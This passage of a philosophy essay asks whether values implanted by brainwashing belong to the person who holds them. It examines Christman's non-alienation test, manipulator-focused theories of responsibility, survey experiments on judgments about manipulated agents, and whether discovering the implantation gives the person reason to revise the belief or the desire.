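The fullest version of Christman's test is in his 2009 book, *The Politics of Persons*. *Autonomous by default* (Quante 2012) quotes its five conditions. Two concern competence: the person can form effective intentions on the basis of the value, and she has a general capacity to reflect on it critically. The other three concern an imagined reflection. First, she imagines, or someone imagines for her, sustained critical reflection on the value under a variety of conditions and in light of an adequate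 description of its history. Second, she would not then feel and judge that the value has no place in an acceptable story of her life. Third, no distorting factors constrain the reflection. Varying the conditions reduces the role of accident, since a reaction that depends on a passing mood will not last.

The revision that solved the piano problem also changed whose reaction counts. On its most natural reading, the 1991 test depended on what the person would have done while the desire was developing, when the old Beth was still there to object. The later test depends on how she would react now that she has the desire, so the old Beth's objection no longer counts. Weimer describes this as replacing a historical theory with a counterfactual one that is still sensitive to history.

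### Two versions of Beth

Suppose the brainwashers left Beth's old dislike of being manipulated intact. When she finds the invoice for the brainwashing, she is furious at the dean. That anger is not yet alienation from philosophy, just as hating a piano teacher is not alienation from the piano. But suppose it spreads. Whenever she opens her manuscript she thinks of the brainwashers, the work starts to feel like something they are doing to her, and she wants her old priorities back. The value then fails Christman's test. It was already failing before she found the invoice, when she was happily canceling dinners, because she would have reacted the same way if someone had told her then. On Frankfurt's account, by contrast, the value was hers until she turned against it.

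Christman's test also handles the clerk's mistake better than Frankfurt's account does. The result depends on how Ann would react if she reflected on an adequate description of how she really became devoted to philosophy, so her horror at an invoice that names her by mistake is irrelevant.

It is less clear how alienated Beth has to be to fail the test. Quante points out that Christman sometimes writes of alienation and sometimes of deep alienation. Deep alienation leaves a person unable to present even a minimally settled sense of herself to others. If only deep alienation counts, Beth would still own her zeal even if she wished she were rid of it, as long as she coped well enough. If milder alienation counts too, the test becomes about as demanding as the wholehearted endorsement that Christman rejected as too strict. Quante adds that judging one of your own traits to be bad is itself a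 way of governing yourself. In his view, that judgment damages autonomy only when it leaves you unable to function.

In the second version, the brainwashers also made Beth indifferent to where her values come from. She reads the invoice with mild curiosity, reflects that everyone gets their values from somewhere, and goes back to her manuscript. She would react this way in any mood and any company. Because she is not alienated from the value, it counts as her own on Christman's test unless something disqualifies her reflection. If nothing does, the dean could have made the implanted value hers by paying slightly more to have the indifference implanted too.

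Christman knew about cases of this kind. In a note to the 1991 article, he criticized Robert Young, who held that a person's desire is autonomous if she still identifies with it after learning how she acquired it. Christman objected that severe enough conditioning could make her keep identifying with the desire even then. In another note, he observed that a manipulator can make a whole life coherent as easily as a single set of desires.

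Christman tries to rule out such cases by banning distorting factors, which he says must not "guarantee" that the self-appraisal has a particular result. His examples are drugs that prevent concentration, torture or intimidation that keeps a person from considering alternatives, and an education that severely limits her chances to ask questions. None of these applies to the indifferent Beth, who can concentrate, imagine living differently, and ask whatever she wants. Her indifference could count as a distortion only because it settles the result in advance. But a devoted father's love also settles what he will conclude about it, and Ann's love of philosophy might do the same. The brainwashers could also have made Beth very unlikely to object, rather than certain not to, and then nothing would guarantee the result.

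Testing the indifference separately does not help either, although Christman wants people to examine their traits one at a time. If Beth learned that the brainwashers had also given her the indifference, she would be indifferent to that.

Weimer objects that the later test will have trouble with psychological twins, because a person's response to imagining that she has learned her history depends on her present psychology, which the twins share. Stated this briefly, the objection claims too much, because Ann and Beth would be responding to different histories. If both dislike being manipulated, Ann can learn that she grew into her devotion and be content, while Beth learns about the contractors and recoils.

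The objection does succeed when both twins are indifferent to their histories. Suppose Ann has never cared where her values came from, and the brainwashers copy this trait into Beth along with the rest. Neither woman rejects her values on learning her history, so both pass the test. Yet their histories still differ, and that difference is what made Beth's value seem foreign in the first place. Weimer suspects that only a theory that makes ownership depend directly on people's histories can handle such pairs.

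### Whose values do the judging

The two versions of Beth get different verdicts because they judge by different attitudes. This is a problem for the first version too. If she judges by her old values, she rejects the new ranking even without learning its history, but if she judges by her new values, she may conclude that the dean behaved disgracefully and also did her an enormous favor, since he gave her what she now thinks most worth having.

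Nobody implanted her old values, but using them as the standard would condemn many ordinary changes. A man who came to love his newborn daughter more than his career might also fail the test, if his earlier self would have been appalled by what he has become. We could use her new values instead, since they are the ones she actually has, but then the dean who implanted them would have set the standard for judging the manipulation.

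Perhaps Beth should judge the new ranking by the values the brainwashers left untouched, such as her honesty and her dislike of being pushed around. But these values are not a neutral standard, because the brainwashers chose which ones to leave, and those that remain are the least likely to make her object to the ranking. Whether she rejects it may depend on whether a single attitude, her dislike of manipulation, survived.

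Christman himself gives an example in which reflection leads a person to reject the wrong part of himself. In Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, Jude loves his cousin Sue, but he is still married to Arabella and had a strict Christian upbringing, so he tells himself that he feels only friendship. Reflection alienates him from a love that, on Christman's reading, is closer to his true nature than his scruples against it. Nobody brainwashed Jude, but the scruples by which he judges his love also have a history. Killmister, in *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, argues more generally that theories based on endorsement or non-alienation have difficulty with certain agents, a problem she calls "authentic alienation".

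Quante poses a dilemma about the standards used in imagined reflection. If they are the person's own, whatever is wrong with her psychology affects the verdict, and she may fail to be alienated when she ought to be. If they are general assumptions about what people need and want, the verdict no longer depends on her personality and biography, which Christman's theory is supposed to respect. For example, an outsider who said "anyone would be horrified by this invoice" would not be reporting what Beth would think.

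Christman's 2009 wording may be an attempt to avoid choosing between past and present. The test is whether the value fits into an acceptable life story, organized by the person around an identity that extends over time. Beth's story has to include the years in which she chose a balanced life, so her old values are taken into account. But she decides whether the story is acceptable. The indifferent Beth could say that she used to spread herself thin, that an unscrupulous dean had her changed, and that this is how she found her vocation. People tell similar stories about illnesses and accidents, and others don't usually conclude that values acquired in this way are foreign to the person who holds them.

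### Possible repairs and what they cost

One possible repair is to count only attitudes the manipulation didn't change when asking whether the person would reject the value. Like Mele's proviso, this would exclude Beth's implanted indifference to manipulation. But excluding it doesn't restore the dislike it replaced, so she may have no remaining basis for objecting to the dean's methods. To get an objection from her, we would have to imagine her with her old dislike, and then we would be judging by her old values after all.

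This repair also requires us to know which attitudes someone has tampered with before we run the test. That takes a theory of tampering, and anyone who has one could apply it directly to Beth's devotion to philosophy without considering how she would react.

If the brainwashers replaced all of Beth's values, she has only implanted values to judge by. If the absence of any objection counts as passing, the most thorough manipulation is the most likely to pass. If it counts as failing, then Suzie Instant, whom a god created with a complete set of values, owns none of them. Young children might not own theirs either, because other people shaped the values by which they first learned to judge. The theory could instead give no verdict in such cases, but these are the cases where a theory would be most useful, since Beth's own view is of little help.

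A second repair would require only that nobody tampered with the person's capacity for reflection, which is close to Dworkin's procedural independence and to Christman's own ban on distortion. This test can be applied even when the implantation was total, because a Beth whose values are all new may still reason well and consider alternatives. But under this test her values are her own, as Frankfurt would have said without asking about her history. The requirement of minimal rationality doesn't change this, because the brainwashers may have made Beth more consistent by removing the many concerns that used to compete for her time.

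One could reply that a person's standards are part of her capacity to reflect, so replacing them all damages that capacity. The totally manipulated Beth would then fail the test. But a religious convert who now judges everything by new standards might fail it too, unless we add that he acquired them legitimately, which again requires a separate theory of which influences are legitimate.

In *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, Hyun defines authentic values more directly, as ones whose causal history is free of coercion, manipulation and constraint. This definition gives a clear answer even when the implantation was total, because it doesn't depend on whether anything in Beth would object. But it also gives her own view of her history no authority. In 1991 Christman argued that for any process a philosopher might call illegitimate, he could imagine someone who autonomously wanted her choices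 formed that way. This is a good objection to a flat ban on certain methods, but Mele's account already makes an exception for people who arrange the bypassing themselves. Beth didn't ask for hers, and at most she doesn't mind it afterwards, which is a weaker kind of permission.

Christman could also accept that the indifferent Beth owns her value, since he is mainly interested in which citizens can speak for themselves in politics. For that purpose, a conception of autonomy should include most adults, and a person can commit herself to a position by defending it in public even if she is mistaken about where it came from. Quante would go further and treat people as autonomous unless someone has a specific reason to doubt it. The invoice is such a reason, but Quante doesn't say what Beth would have to do to answer it.

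A reviewer of the 2009 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks the hypothetical test fits this political purpose badly, because someone who has never questioned her way of life could pass it, and other people could decide on her behalf that she would. The reviewer would require at least some actual reflection. Beth could meet that requirement by reading the invoice and thinking it over, whether or not the brainwashers had made her indifferent. She should keep her vote and her right to refuse medical treatment even if they had replaced all her values, and an advantage of a lenient test is that it allows this. Her old friend has a different question, which is whether the woman canceling dinner is really speaking for Beth, and Beth's indifference may make the friend more worried.

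## Whether it matters that a person did the implanting

Would Beth's new values be any more her own if no person had implanted them? Suppose the dean never hired the brainwashers, and one night a freak electrical storm over Beth's house rearranged her priorities exactly as they would have done. She wakes up as Ann's psychological twin, feels the same surprise, and tells herself the same false story that her old life had gone stale. In the original case, when Beth cancels dinner, her old friend might say that it is really the dean talking, but nobody could say that if a storm had changed her.

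Frankfurt would say that Beth's implanted values are hers whether brainwashers or a storm produced them, because only her present psychology counts. On Mele's 1995 account, they are foreign in both cases, because the storm bypassed her capacities as thoroughly as the brainwashers did. Christman's test could give different results for the two cases, but only if hearing about the storm would alienate Beth from her values less than reading the invoice would.

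Other philosophers think the manipulator's involvement matters in itself. De Marco and Cyr, who survey these "manipulator-focused views", say they share the idea that being subject to another agent's will affects a person's freedom and responsibility. Pereboom counts the absence of intentional manipulation among the prominent conditions his opponents have proposed.

Views on which it matters that a person did the implanting get much of their appeal from the case of Ernie, whose zygote Diana designed. Bypassing views give no grounds for excusing him. Bernie is exactly like Ernie except that his zygote came about in the ordinary way, so if Ernie is less responsible than Bernie, it must be because Diana designed him.

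### How a manipulator might matter

Gideon Yaffe compares two prisoners. Someone confines the first in a dark room from early childhood and conditions him to be docile, so that he will never rebel against a certain monarch. The second undergoes the same confinement and conditioning through misfortune alone. If the first prisoner started to become independent, his jailer would make him docile again, but nothing would do this to the second. Yaffe concludes that "fewer lives are available" to the manipulated prisoner. Similarly, if the brainwashing had only half worked on Beth, the dean would presumably have sent the team back, whereas nothing would have stepped in to complete the change if a storm had caused it.

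De Marco and Cyr point out that manipulators can die as soon as they have finished, and their victims don't seem any freer for it. In Frankfurt's famous example, a neuroscientist monitors a man's brain and will step in if the man is about to make the wrong choice, but the man makes the right one unaided. Many philosophers think he is responsible even though he had no other choice available. So a manipulator's presence excuses the victim only if the manipulator actually intervened.

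Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias offer a more exact proposal based on an "interventionist" theory of causation. On this theory, roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first, while leaving the background alone, would reliably change the second. Causes can be stronger or weaker in two respects, reliability and stability. A world-class darts player's decision about where to aim is a more reliable cause of where the dart lands than a beginner's is. A shot to the heart is a more stable cause of death than a shot to the leg because it kills in a wider range of circumstances. The shot to the leg may not kill if there is a hospital nearby. Deery and Nahmias define the causal source of an event as the earlier factor with the strongest relation to it in both respects. They hold that a person is fully responsible for an action only if its causal source lies in her own psychology.

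Suppose Ernie has just decided to perform the action Diana wants when his sister sends him a message saying that she has landed on Mars. He is so overcome with pride that he forgets what he was going to do, so his decision doesn't lead to the action. But Diana would have foreseen the message and designed a different zygote to ensure the action. Her decision would therefore lead to the action in a wider range of circumstances than his own would, which makes her its source. Nobody planned Bernie's actions in this way, so he is the source of what he does.

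This makes the meaning of the friend's remark about the dean fairly definite. If the dean had wanted Beth to devote herself to committee work, he would have ordered that instead, and she would now be happily chairing committees. A storm has no plan, and if it had passed half a mile to the north, she would have kept her old life. But unlike a goddess, the dean can't foresee the flat tire that will keep Beth away from the office tonight, and it isn't obvious that his decision is a better predictor of her evenings than her own.

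Deery and Nahmias also argue, in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, that manipulation arguments wrongly assume determinism implies that perfect prediction is possible. Without perfect prediction, they say, no one could even form the kind of effective intention that a deterministic manipulator needs. De Marco and Cyr reply that people carry out long-term intentions all the time without predicting perfectly. The dean, for example, needed only a competent team and a rough idea of what Beth would do afterward.

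Eric Christian Barnes focuses more on where the idea of an action comes from. He calls a person's idea creative if she did not acquire it through communication from her community. Someone communicates an idea if he grasps it, intends another person to grasp it, and does something that transmits it to her. On his view, a person is fully free in doing something only if she acts creatively in at least one possible situation that differs from the actual one only in limited ways. Barnes counts Diana as part of Ernie's community because she directly shapes how he develops. If she transmitted the idea of the action to him through his zygote, Ernie lacks the creativity that Bernie has.

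De Marco and Cyr find it hard to see how altering a zygote communicates anything. Barnes's condition also doesn't fit Beth's case well. The dean had already urged her to work longer hours, and Ann, down the hall, was already doing so. The idea would have come from Beth's community just as much if he had openly persuaded her instead of having her brainwashed, so creativity can't distinguish persuasion from brainwashing.

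Two further proposals rely more directly on the manipulator's purposes. Robyn Repko Waller argues that a person deserves less blame or praise for an action if someone else effectively intended it and intervened to bring it about, unless she arranged this herself. On this view, even a man who eats a candy bar at a friend's suggestion is slightly less to blame for eating it, and Waller's conditions don't explain why Ernie's excuse should be much better than his. Marcela Herdova suggests that Ernie is Diana's tool. She lists typical signs that someone is being used as a tool, including that the user acts covertly, has an interest in the result, and would have got a different result had he wanted one. Nearly all of these signs are present in the dean's treatment of Beth, but none are present when a storm changes someone.

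### Storms and wrong addresses

The obvious test is to remove the manipulator. Natalie is as kind as Sally was, until an electromagnetic storm passes over her house one night and changes her as the psychologists changed Sally. She wakes up, thinks it over, and kills her neighbor. In their introduction to manipulation cases, De Marco and Cyr expect that many people will excuse Natalie too. They also use the story to check for bias. People might excuse Sally only because they are so angry at her manipulators, but in Natalie's case there is nobody to be angry at.

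Defenders of manipulator-focused views often accept that Natalie is responsible. De Marco and Cyr add cases that are harder for them to accept, in which manipulation has results the manipulators didn't intend. In one, the psychologists mean to change a woman named Hallie but have the wrong address and change Sally instead, who then kills George. In another, they mean to change Sally, and she kills George as planned, but a second neighbor, Henry, sees her getting rid of the body, so she kills him too. Because nobody intended Sally to kill Henry, Waller's and Barnes's conditions don't excuse her for killing him, though they do excuse her for killing George that same day.

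Suppose the brainwashers had made a similar mistake and confused Beth with a colleague, and the dean was appalled when he found out. Nobody would have planned her new life, and she would not be anyone's tool. But she would still have lost the priorities she had worked out over years, and she would have had no more say than if the change had been intended.

Accidental changes to a person's values are a problem for Deery and Nahmias's account. De Marco and Cyr imagine Mac driving a truck that carries a machine for rewriting a person's values by radio. He drifts onto a rumble strip, and his coffee cup falls on the button. The signal hits Claudia, a kind woman asleep on a passing bus, and she goes home and kills her neighbor. If the cup had fallen a moment later, nothing would have happened to her, so the accident is a very unstable cause of the killing. On Deery and Nahmias's account, the source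 therefore appears to be Claudia's own decision.

In a variant of the case, Mac was on his way to Claudia's house to do exactly this to her. He learns from his phone that the machine has fired, works out whom it hit, and waits. His plan is a stable cause, because if the cup had stayed where it was, he would have used the machine on her that evening. Mac is now the source of the killing, although the signal, its effect on Claudia, and her reasoning afterward are all the same. De Marco and Cyr think this is a strange result for responsibility. It would be even stranger for ownership, since whether Claudia's values were her own would depend on where Mac had been going.

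De Marco and Cyr think every existing view has some counterintuitive consequence, which for bypassing views is the verdict on Ernie, and they don't rule out manipulator-focused views. But the verdict on Ernie is easier to accept about ownership than about responsibility, so the strongest reason for bringing in the manipulator is much weaker for ownership.

Deery and Nahmias's own method even suggests that the storm and the dean are alike in this respect. Their method looks for the source of an action. To ask about ownership, we could instead look for the source of Beth's new ranking, which puts philosophy first. Her earlier psychology was firmly against that ranking, so the source lies outside her in both cases. The dean wronged her, which a storm cannot do, and this may give her a separate reason to reconsider the value, but it doesn't make the value any more foreign to her.

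### Liu's dilemma

Xiaofei Liu defends manipulator-focused views by denying that natural forces excuse anyone. In his case Machine Induction, as De Marco quotes it, Professor Plum grows up surrounded by random radio signals from a machine that nobody designed or controls. The signals happen to give him his character, values and patterns of reasoning, and they prompt particular thoughts in particular situations. He thinks like an ordinary person and meets the usual compatibilist conditions. Under their influence, he plans and carries out White's murder. Liu sees no important difference between this Plum and anyone else in a deterministic world, so he thinks a compatibilist should hold Plum responsible.

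Liu then uses the machine example to argue against bypassing views. A bypassing theorist might say that Plum isn't responsible because the signals bypassed his control over his mental life. Liu argues that ordinary causes in a deterministic world would then bypass everyone's control, so the theorist would have to give up compatibilism. The theorist might instead say that Plum is responsible because ordinary causes don't bypass anyone's control and the machine is no different from them. Liu then puts a person in charge of the machine. Since the signals and their effects stay the same, the theorist must also hold the manipulated Plum responsible, which is the hard-line reply she wanted to avoid.

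De Marco answers that the two halves of the dilemma rely on different versions of the story. In a strong version, the signals transform Plum as suddenly and radically as the psychologists transformed Sally, so Mele's principle excuses him. But determinism doesn't transform ordinary people like this, and they often use their capacities for reflection when they form values. When they act on something they acquired through bypassing, it may be as mild as Carl's implanted urge to snack. So the theorist can excuse Plum and remain a compatibilist.

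In a weak version, the signals are only cues, like a provoking remark from a friend who knows Plum well. This Plum is responsible, and he would be just as responsible if a person had sent the signals. De Marco doubts that a compatibilist should find this hard to accept. He quotes McKenna, who compares such slight influences to the effect of bad digestion or a spike in blood sugar on a decision.

This is a good answer to the dilemma as Liu states it, because Liu needs a single version of the case that supports both halves. But many versions fall between the strong and the weak, and De Marco admits that judgments about them will be messy. He suggests that responsibility may decrease as the change becomes more severe or does more damage to the person's capacities. He is also unsure what to say about a Plum who has received such signals all his life, since the answer would depend on what each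 signal did. Beth's storm belongs somewhere in the middle, because it reordered nearly everything she cared about but did not make her want anything that had been unthinkable to her.

### Experiments on manipulated agents

Philosophers on both sides appeal to what "many will think" about people like Natalie, and psychologists and philosophers have tested this in studies. For *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, Sripada asked 240 people about Bill, who kills Mrs. White after careful thought and wholeheartedly endorses the killing. Half read that Dr. Z, an expert in indoctrination, had taken Bill from an orphanage as a baby and secretly raised him to want Mrs. White dead. The other half read that Dr. Z had planned this, but another family adopted Bill first and he came to hate her by chance. In the first group, 36 percent agreed that Bill killed her of his own free will, compared with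 91 percent in the second.

Sripada also asked whether Bill's upbringing had kept important information from him, and whether the killing reflected the person he was "deep down inside". In a statistical model, the answers to these questions accounted for 82 percent of the effect of the manipulation on judgments of free will, and the remaining effect was not statistically significant. He then gave another 120 people the manipulation story with an extra paragraph explaining that Bill had learned about morality and knew the truth about White. Of these, 66 percent said that Bill acted of his own free will. Sripada concludes that people excuse manipulated agents because they imagine damage to the agents' minds. If so, people are not responding to the agents' lack of ultimate control over their values, which is what incompatibilists emphasize.

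The extra paragraph is better evidence for this than the statistical model. Two of the three questions about Bill's deeper self mentioned Dr. Z, asking for instance whether Dr. Z constrained Bill to act differently from how he really wanted to. People who had already decided that Dr. Z took away Bill's freedom might have agreed for that reason. Even with the extra paragraph, fewer people considered Bill free than when Dr. Z never carried out his plan.

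Sripada's questions about the deeper self come closest to asking about ownership. On average, 38 percent of people agreed that the killing in the original manipulation story did not reflect the real Bill, and 32 percent agreed when given the extra paragraph. So although few people in the first study called Bill free, most did not say the killing was foreign to him. Some of them may have thought that a person can be unfree when acting on values that are really his. But Bill is more like Ernie than like Beth, because Dr. Z raised him from infancy and had no settled outlook to erase.

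Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality*, tested whether a manipulator's intentions affect how much people blame the manipulated person when that person's situation stays the same. They told 78 people about a government that destroys farm machinery and food stores. Hungry industrial workers then raid a village, stealing food and killing people. Participants gave the workers an average blame rating of 4.35 when the government had planned the raid and 5.32 when it had caused the shortage by accident, even though the workers knew nothing of the government's intentions in either story. In a second study, with 334 people, the government always planned a raid, but the workers sometimes attacked a different village from the one it intended. Participants blamed the workers slightly more when they attacked a different village (4.27) than when they attacked the intended one (3.89).

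Phillips and Shaw used four different stories, in samples of 189 and 405 people, to test whether the workers get less blame simply because a scheming government absorbs more of it. The effect was explained by how far participants thought the manipulator had made the others act, not by how badly they thought of him. This is roughly what Deery and Nahmias would predict, and they cite the research in support of their view. De Marco and Cyr answer that the effect is small and that nobody in these stories undergoes a radical change of values. The second point matters more here, because the government made the workers hungry but did not change what they cared about.

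Murray and Lombrozo (2016), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, tested the effect of intention separately from that of implanting a desire. They ran seven experiments, each with 480 people, using stories in which a chain of events ends in a death. In one story, a tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperately want to kill someone, and he deliberately knocks a table into a man named Cedric, killing him. In the contrasting version, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman kills Cedric because he would rather kill someone than be scalded.

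In three of the experiments, responsibility ratings for the second person did not differ significantly by whether the first was human, acted intentionally, or foresaw the immediate effects. The other four compared the conditions below. The ratings are for a second person who intends the death, and they combine judgments of blame, moral responsibility, free will and causation on a scale from 1 to 7.

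| Less manipulative version | More manipulative version | Rating in less manipulative version | Rating in more manipulative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| An animal, object or robot sets off the events | A person implants the desire in order to cause the death | 5.74 | 3.52 |
| The first person only foresees the second person's action | The first person intends that action | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| The first person intends the action but not the death | The first person also intends the death and arranges the surroundings to cause it | 5.44 | 4.87 |
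| The first person intends the death and arranges the surroundings | The first person intends the death and implants the desire | 5.42 | 3.63 |

In the last and most informative comparison, the first person wants the death in both versions, but ratings for the second person fall by almost two points when his desire comes from a drug or something similar. Changing only the first person's intentions lowers those ratings by about half a point or less. This suggests that people care much more about how someone acquired a desire than about whether anyone planned it, as a bypassing theorist would expect.

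None of the seven experiments, however, included a desire implanted by accident. De Marco and Cyr note that the businessman in the pigeon story was already willing to kill to avoid being scalded, whereas the drugged businessman changed greatly. Comparing the two stories therefore can't show how much the tourist's plan matters apart from the drug, which would require a case in which the pigeon drops the pill.

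A 2013 study by Adam Feltz comes closer. Murray and Lombrozo report that his participants gave significantly different ratings of free will, responsibility and blame in all four of Pereboom's cases. Manipulation by a brain tumor also reduced their ratings of responsibility significantly less than manipulation by an intentional agent did. If people react to storms as they do to tumors, they will excuse Natalie less readily than Sally, and De Marco and Cyr may be too confident in their expectation about her.

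These findings show that people give some weight to a manipulator's intentions, but not that they are right to. Two explanations predict the same ratings. Deery and Nahmias can say that participants correctly notice where the source of the action lies, while their opponents can say that a scheming government is such a striking cause that participants overlook what the workers themselves decided.

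The wording of survey questions also matters. In earlier surveys, people who thought that determinism rules out free will also tended to agree that, under determinism, a person's decisions "have no effect" on what she does. The researchers took this as confusion, since decisions still cause actions in that case. Björnsson and Pereboom (2014), in *Free Will Skepticism and Bypassing*, object that participants may have meant only that decisions are not the ultimate source of anything. Only ten of 69 people chose "disagree" or "strongly disagree" for a plainer statement, that earlier events cause an action by affecting what the person believes and wants. Agreement with it had almost no correlation with their views on free will.

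The question "Is this value really her own?" is at least as open to different readings. Participants could take it to mean whether Beth endorses the value, whether it fits the rest of her character, or whether she acquired it in a legitimate way, and a study would have to separate these. The study could describe the same change in Beth to everyone, but tell half the participants that the dean caused it and the other half that the storm did. It could then ask whether her love of philosophy is her own separately from whether she was to blame for slighting her friend.

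## What learning of the implantation gives a person reason to do

Beth finds the invoice on a Friday in December. On Monday she can be at her desk by seven, as she has been all year, or do something else. She can choose without first working out whether her love of philosophy is authentic, but she needs to know whether the invoice gives her a reason to stop.

Learning of the implantation may affect the two parts of her value differently. She values a life devoted to philosophy in Mele's thin sense, which means that she believes such a life is good and wants to live it. The belief can be true or false, so learning where it came from may give her evidence that it is false. It is harder to see what the discovery could be evidence of in the case of her desire, because a desire is neither true nor false.

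### The belief that philosophy comes first

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that people of his generation who had trained at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic statements (roughly, between statements true by meaning alone and statements whose truth depends on how the world is). Those who had trained at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) uses his case to introduce irrelevant influences, factors that affect what someone believes but have no bearing on whether the belief is true. Examples include Cohen's choice of school and the dean's contract with the brainwashers.

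Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin) thought that learning where a conviction came from should not trouble anyone who has good reasons for it. She can count herself lucky that her upbringing led her to the right view. Beth could likewise say that philosophy really is worth devoting her whole life to, and that she was lucky the dean paid to have a true conviction implanted in her.

Vavova imagines an experiment in which a participant reads data on pet therapy for elderly patients and becomes convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell her that they subliminally primed half the participants to read the data that way, but that they can't reveal which half. She can't reassure herself by reasoning that pet therapy works, that she believes it does, and that she must therefore have been in the unprimed half, because that reasoning relies on the judgment she has cause to doubt. Vavova concludes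 that people should lower their confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good reason, independent of the belief and the arguments for it, to think they are mistaken.

Beth has such a reason. Even if she sets aside her conviction and the arguments she now finds persuasive, she knows that the dean wanted more publications and chose Ann's ranking of values because it produced them. Nobody involved was trying to find out what is worth doing. Beth therefore has evidence that other people raised her confidence for reasons unconnected with the truth. The fact that she would hold the belief even if it were false would not be enough, because that is true of anyone who holds a false belief, including a traveler who reasonably trusts a misprinted timetable. Vavova notes that people often can't correct for an influence because they don't know how it affected them, but Beth remembers how highly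 she used to rate philosophy, so she knows which way to correct.

The brainwashers copied the ranking from Ann, who presumably had some reasons for it, so the belief is better supported than one picked at random. But it is only as well supported as Ann's own view, and the dean chose Ann for her output, not her judgment. The old Beth's disagreement with Ann also counts against the belief, since she had thought about the question for years.

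Vavova reports Roger White's view that irrelevant influences are worrying only because they point to disagreements of this kind. Vavova replies that if a dictator had brainwashed everyone, nobody would disagree, but anyone who found out would still have reason to doubt. Beth has both grounds for doubt. She might reasonably return most of the way to her old estimate, but she need not go all the way, because she has spent a year doing philosophy more intensively than before and may have learned something about it, even if her good mood was implanted.

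This assumes that one ranking is right. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, argues that the same evidence sometimes permits more than one rational belief, because people can reasonably weigh evidence by different standards. She then asks why a logic student should doubt her answer on learning that her teacher may have given her a drug that distorts reasoning. Schoenfield's explanation is that the student's answer may be irrational, rather than that it may be false.

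Schoenfield imagines a perfectly rational man who sits in a cave and thinks through the evidence about God, without drugs or a community to influence him. He concludes that God exists, and recognizes that someone else could rationally conclude the opposite. If he sets aside his own reasoning, he has no reason to expect that he would reach the true conclusion, since the evidence permitted either. A rule that required him to doubt any belief that might be false from this neutral position would make him give up his belief even though nothing had gone wrong. It would also leave no cases in which the evidence permits two answers. Schoenfield therefore thinks that a woman who learns that she would have been an atheist had she grown up elsewhere may keep her faith, provided that her community taught her a rational way of weighing evidence.

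There seem to be several reasonable views about how much of a life to give to philosophy, including Ann's and the old Beth's. If the brainwashers gave Beth a rational way of weighing these things, Schoenfield's argument allows her to keep her belief. Schoenfield is less sure about influences that come late, such as Cohen's graduate training. A belief acquired in adulthood may conflict with a person's existing standards without her noticing, while a belief acquired in childhood has usually helped to shape her other beliefs. Beth should therefore check whether her ranking fits her other beliefs. She may still think, for example, that people who neglect their friends usually regret it. But if the brainwashers removed every such conflict, Schoenfield's reason for concern disappears, so more thorough brainwashing would have made the belief safer to keep. Vavova's principle avoids this result,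 because Beth's knowledge of the dean's purposes gives her reason for doubt however well her beliefs fit together.

Schoenfield also accepts the odd consequence that a person should refuse a pill that would give her different rational standards, but need not worry if she discovers that she has already taken it. She should refuse it because, by her present standards, it would make her less likely to believe the truth. Likewise, Beth may now be right to keep the values that brainwashing gave her, even though her old self would have been right to refuse it.

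Sally's case is easier. She believes that killing her neighbor George is a good thing to do if she can get away with it. Few people would call this one of several reasonable views, so Schoenfield's argument does not justify keeping it after she learns it was implanted.

All of this assumes that Beth's belief is an attempt to get something right. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, points out that arguments from the evolutionary origins of people's evaluative beliefs presuppose objectivism, the view that value does not depend on people's attitudes. Using the invoice to challenge Beth's belief requires a similar assumption. If what is good for Beth depends only on what she now cares about, the brainwashers changed what is good for her rather than misleading her about it, so the invoice is no evidence that she is wrong. It could still bear on more factual beliefs, such as her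 opinion of her own papers.

Independent assessment isn't always possible. Vavova imagines a version of Cohen whose every belief rests on his belief in the analytic/synthetic distinction. If he set that belief aside, he would have nothing to judge it by, so her principle doesn't require him to revise it. A person whose mind the brainwashers had completely rebuilt might be in this position. Beth isn't, because she remembers her old reasons and can talk to people who weren't manipulated.

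Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", in which learning about an irrelevant influence causes worry without justifying giving up the belief. Yarandi argues that the person then has a practical reason to address the worry. If Beth remains unsure how much confidence to give up, she could ask her old friend to recall what Beth used to say about philosophy, or put the manuscript away for a month and then see how important it seems.

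### The desire without the belief

Beth could coherently stop believing that philosophy deserves first place in her life and still want to go to the office. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simple theory on which desiring something is just being disposed to act so as to bring it about. On this theory, a desire doesn't require believing that its object is good, so she can have the desire without holding any such belief for the discovery that it was implanted to undercut.

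Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, defends a broadly Humean position on such desires. He calls a desire basic, whatever its history, if no other desire, together with the person's beliefs, motivates it. Someone might so often enjoy a cold drink after turning on a faucet that she comes to want to turn on faucets for its own sake, and that desire is now basic. Similarly, philosophy can be an end for Beth even though the dean wanted her to love it so that she would publish more.

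Hume held that desires don't represent anything and so can't be contrary to reason, except when they depend on an unreasonable belief. Hubin thinks this argument fails, because actions can be irrational even when no belief behind them is. A gambler may know that each spin of a wheel is independent of the last and still bet as though it weren't. But Hubin defends Hume's conclusion about basic desires. A basic desire gives a person some reason to act as long as it is logically possible to satisfy it. Beth's leftover desire therefore gives her a reason to write, and the invoice does not remove that reason.

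The invoice does matter to desires that depend on beliefs. In Hubin's example, an investor wants shares in a company because she expects them to make her money, but she has no reason to buy them if they are about to crash. Beth may have left her choir because she thought she had grown tired of singing. She now knows that the brainwashing better explains her boredom. If she wanted her evenings free only because she believed she had naturally lost interest in her old pleasures, even a Humean will tell her to reconsider.

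Richard Brandt proposed a stricter test in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). It counts a desire as irrational if the desire would not survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly calls to mind the relevant facts. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt excluded every other influence, including praise, rewards and the prestige of a therapist. To apply the test, Beth would spend some weeks picturing the brainwashers at work, the dean's reasons for hiring them, and the life she had before. If her desire to do philosophy faded, Brandt would call it irrational.

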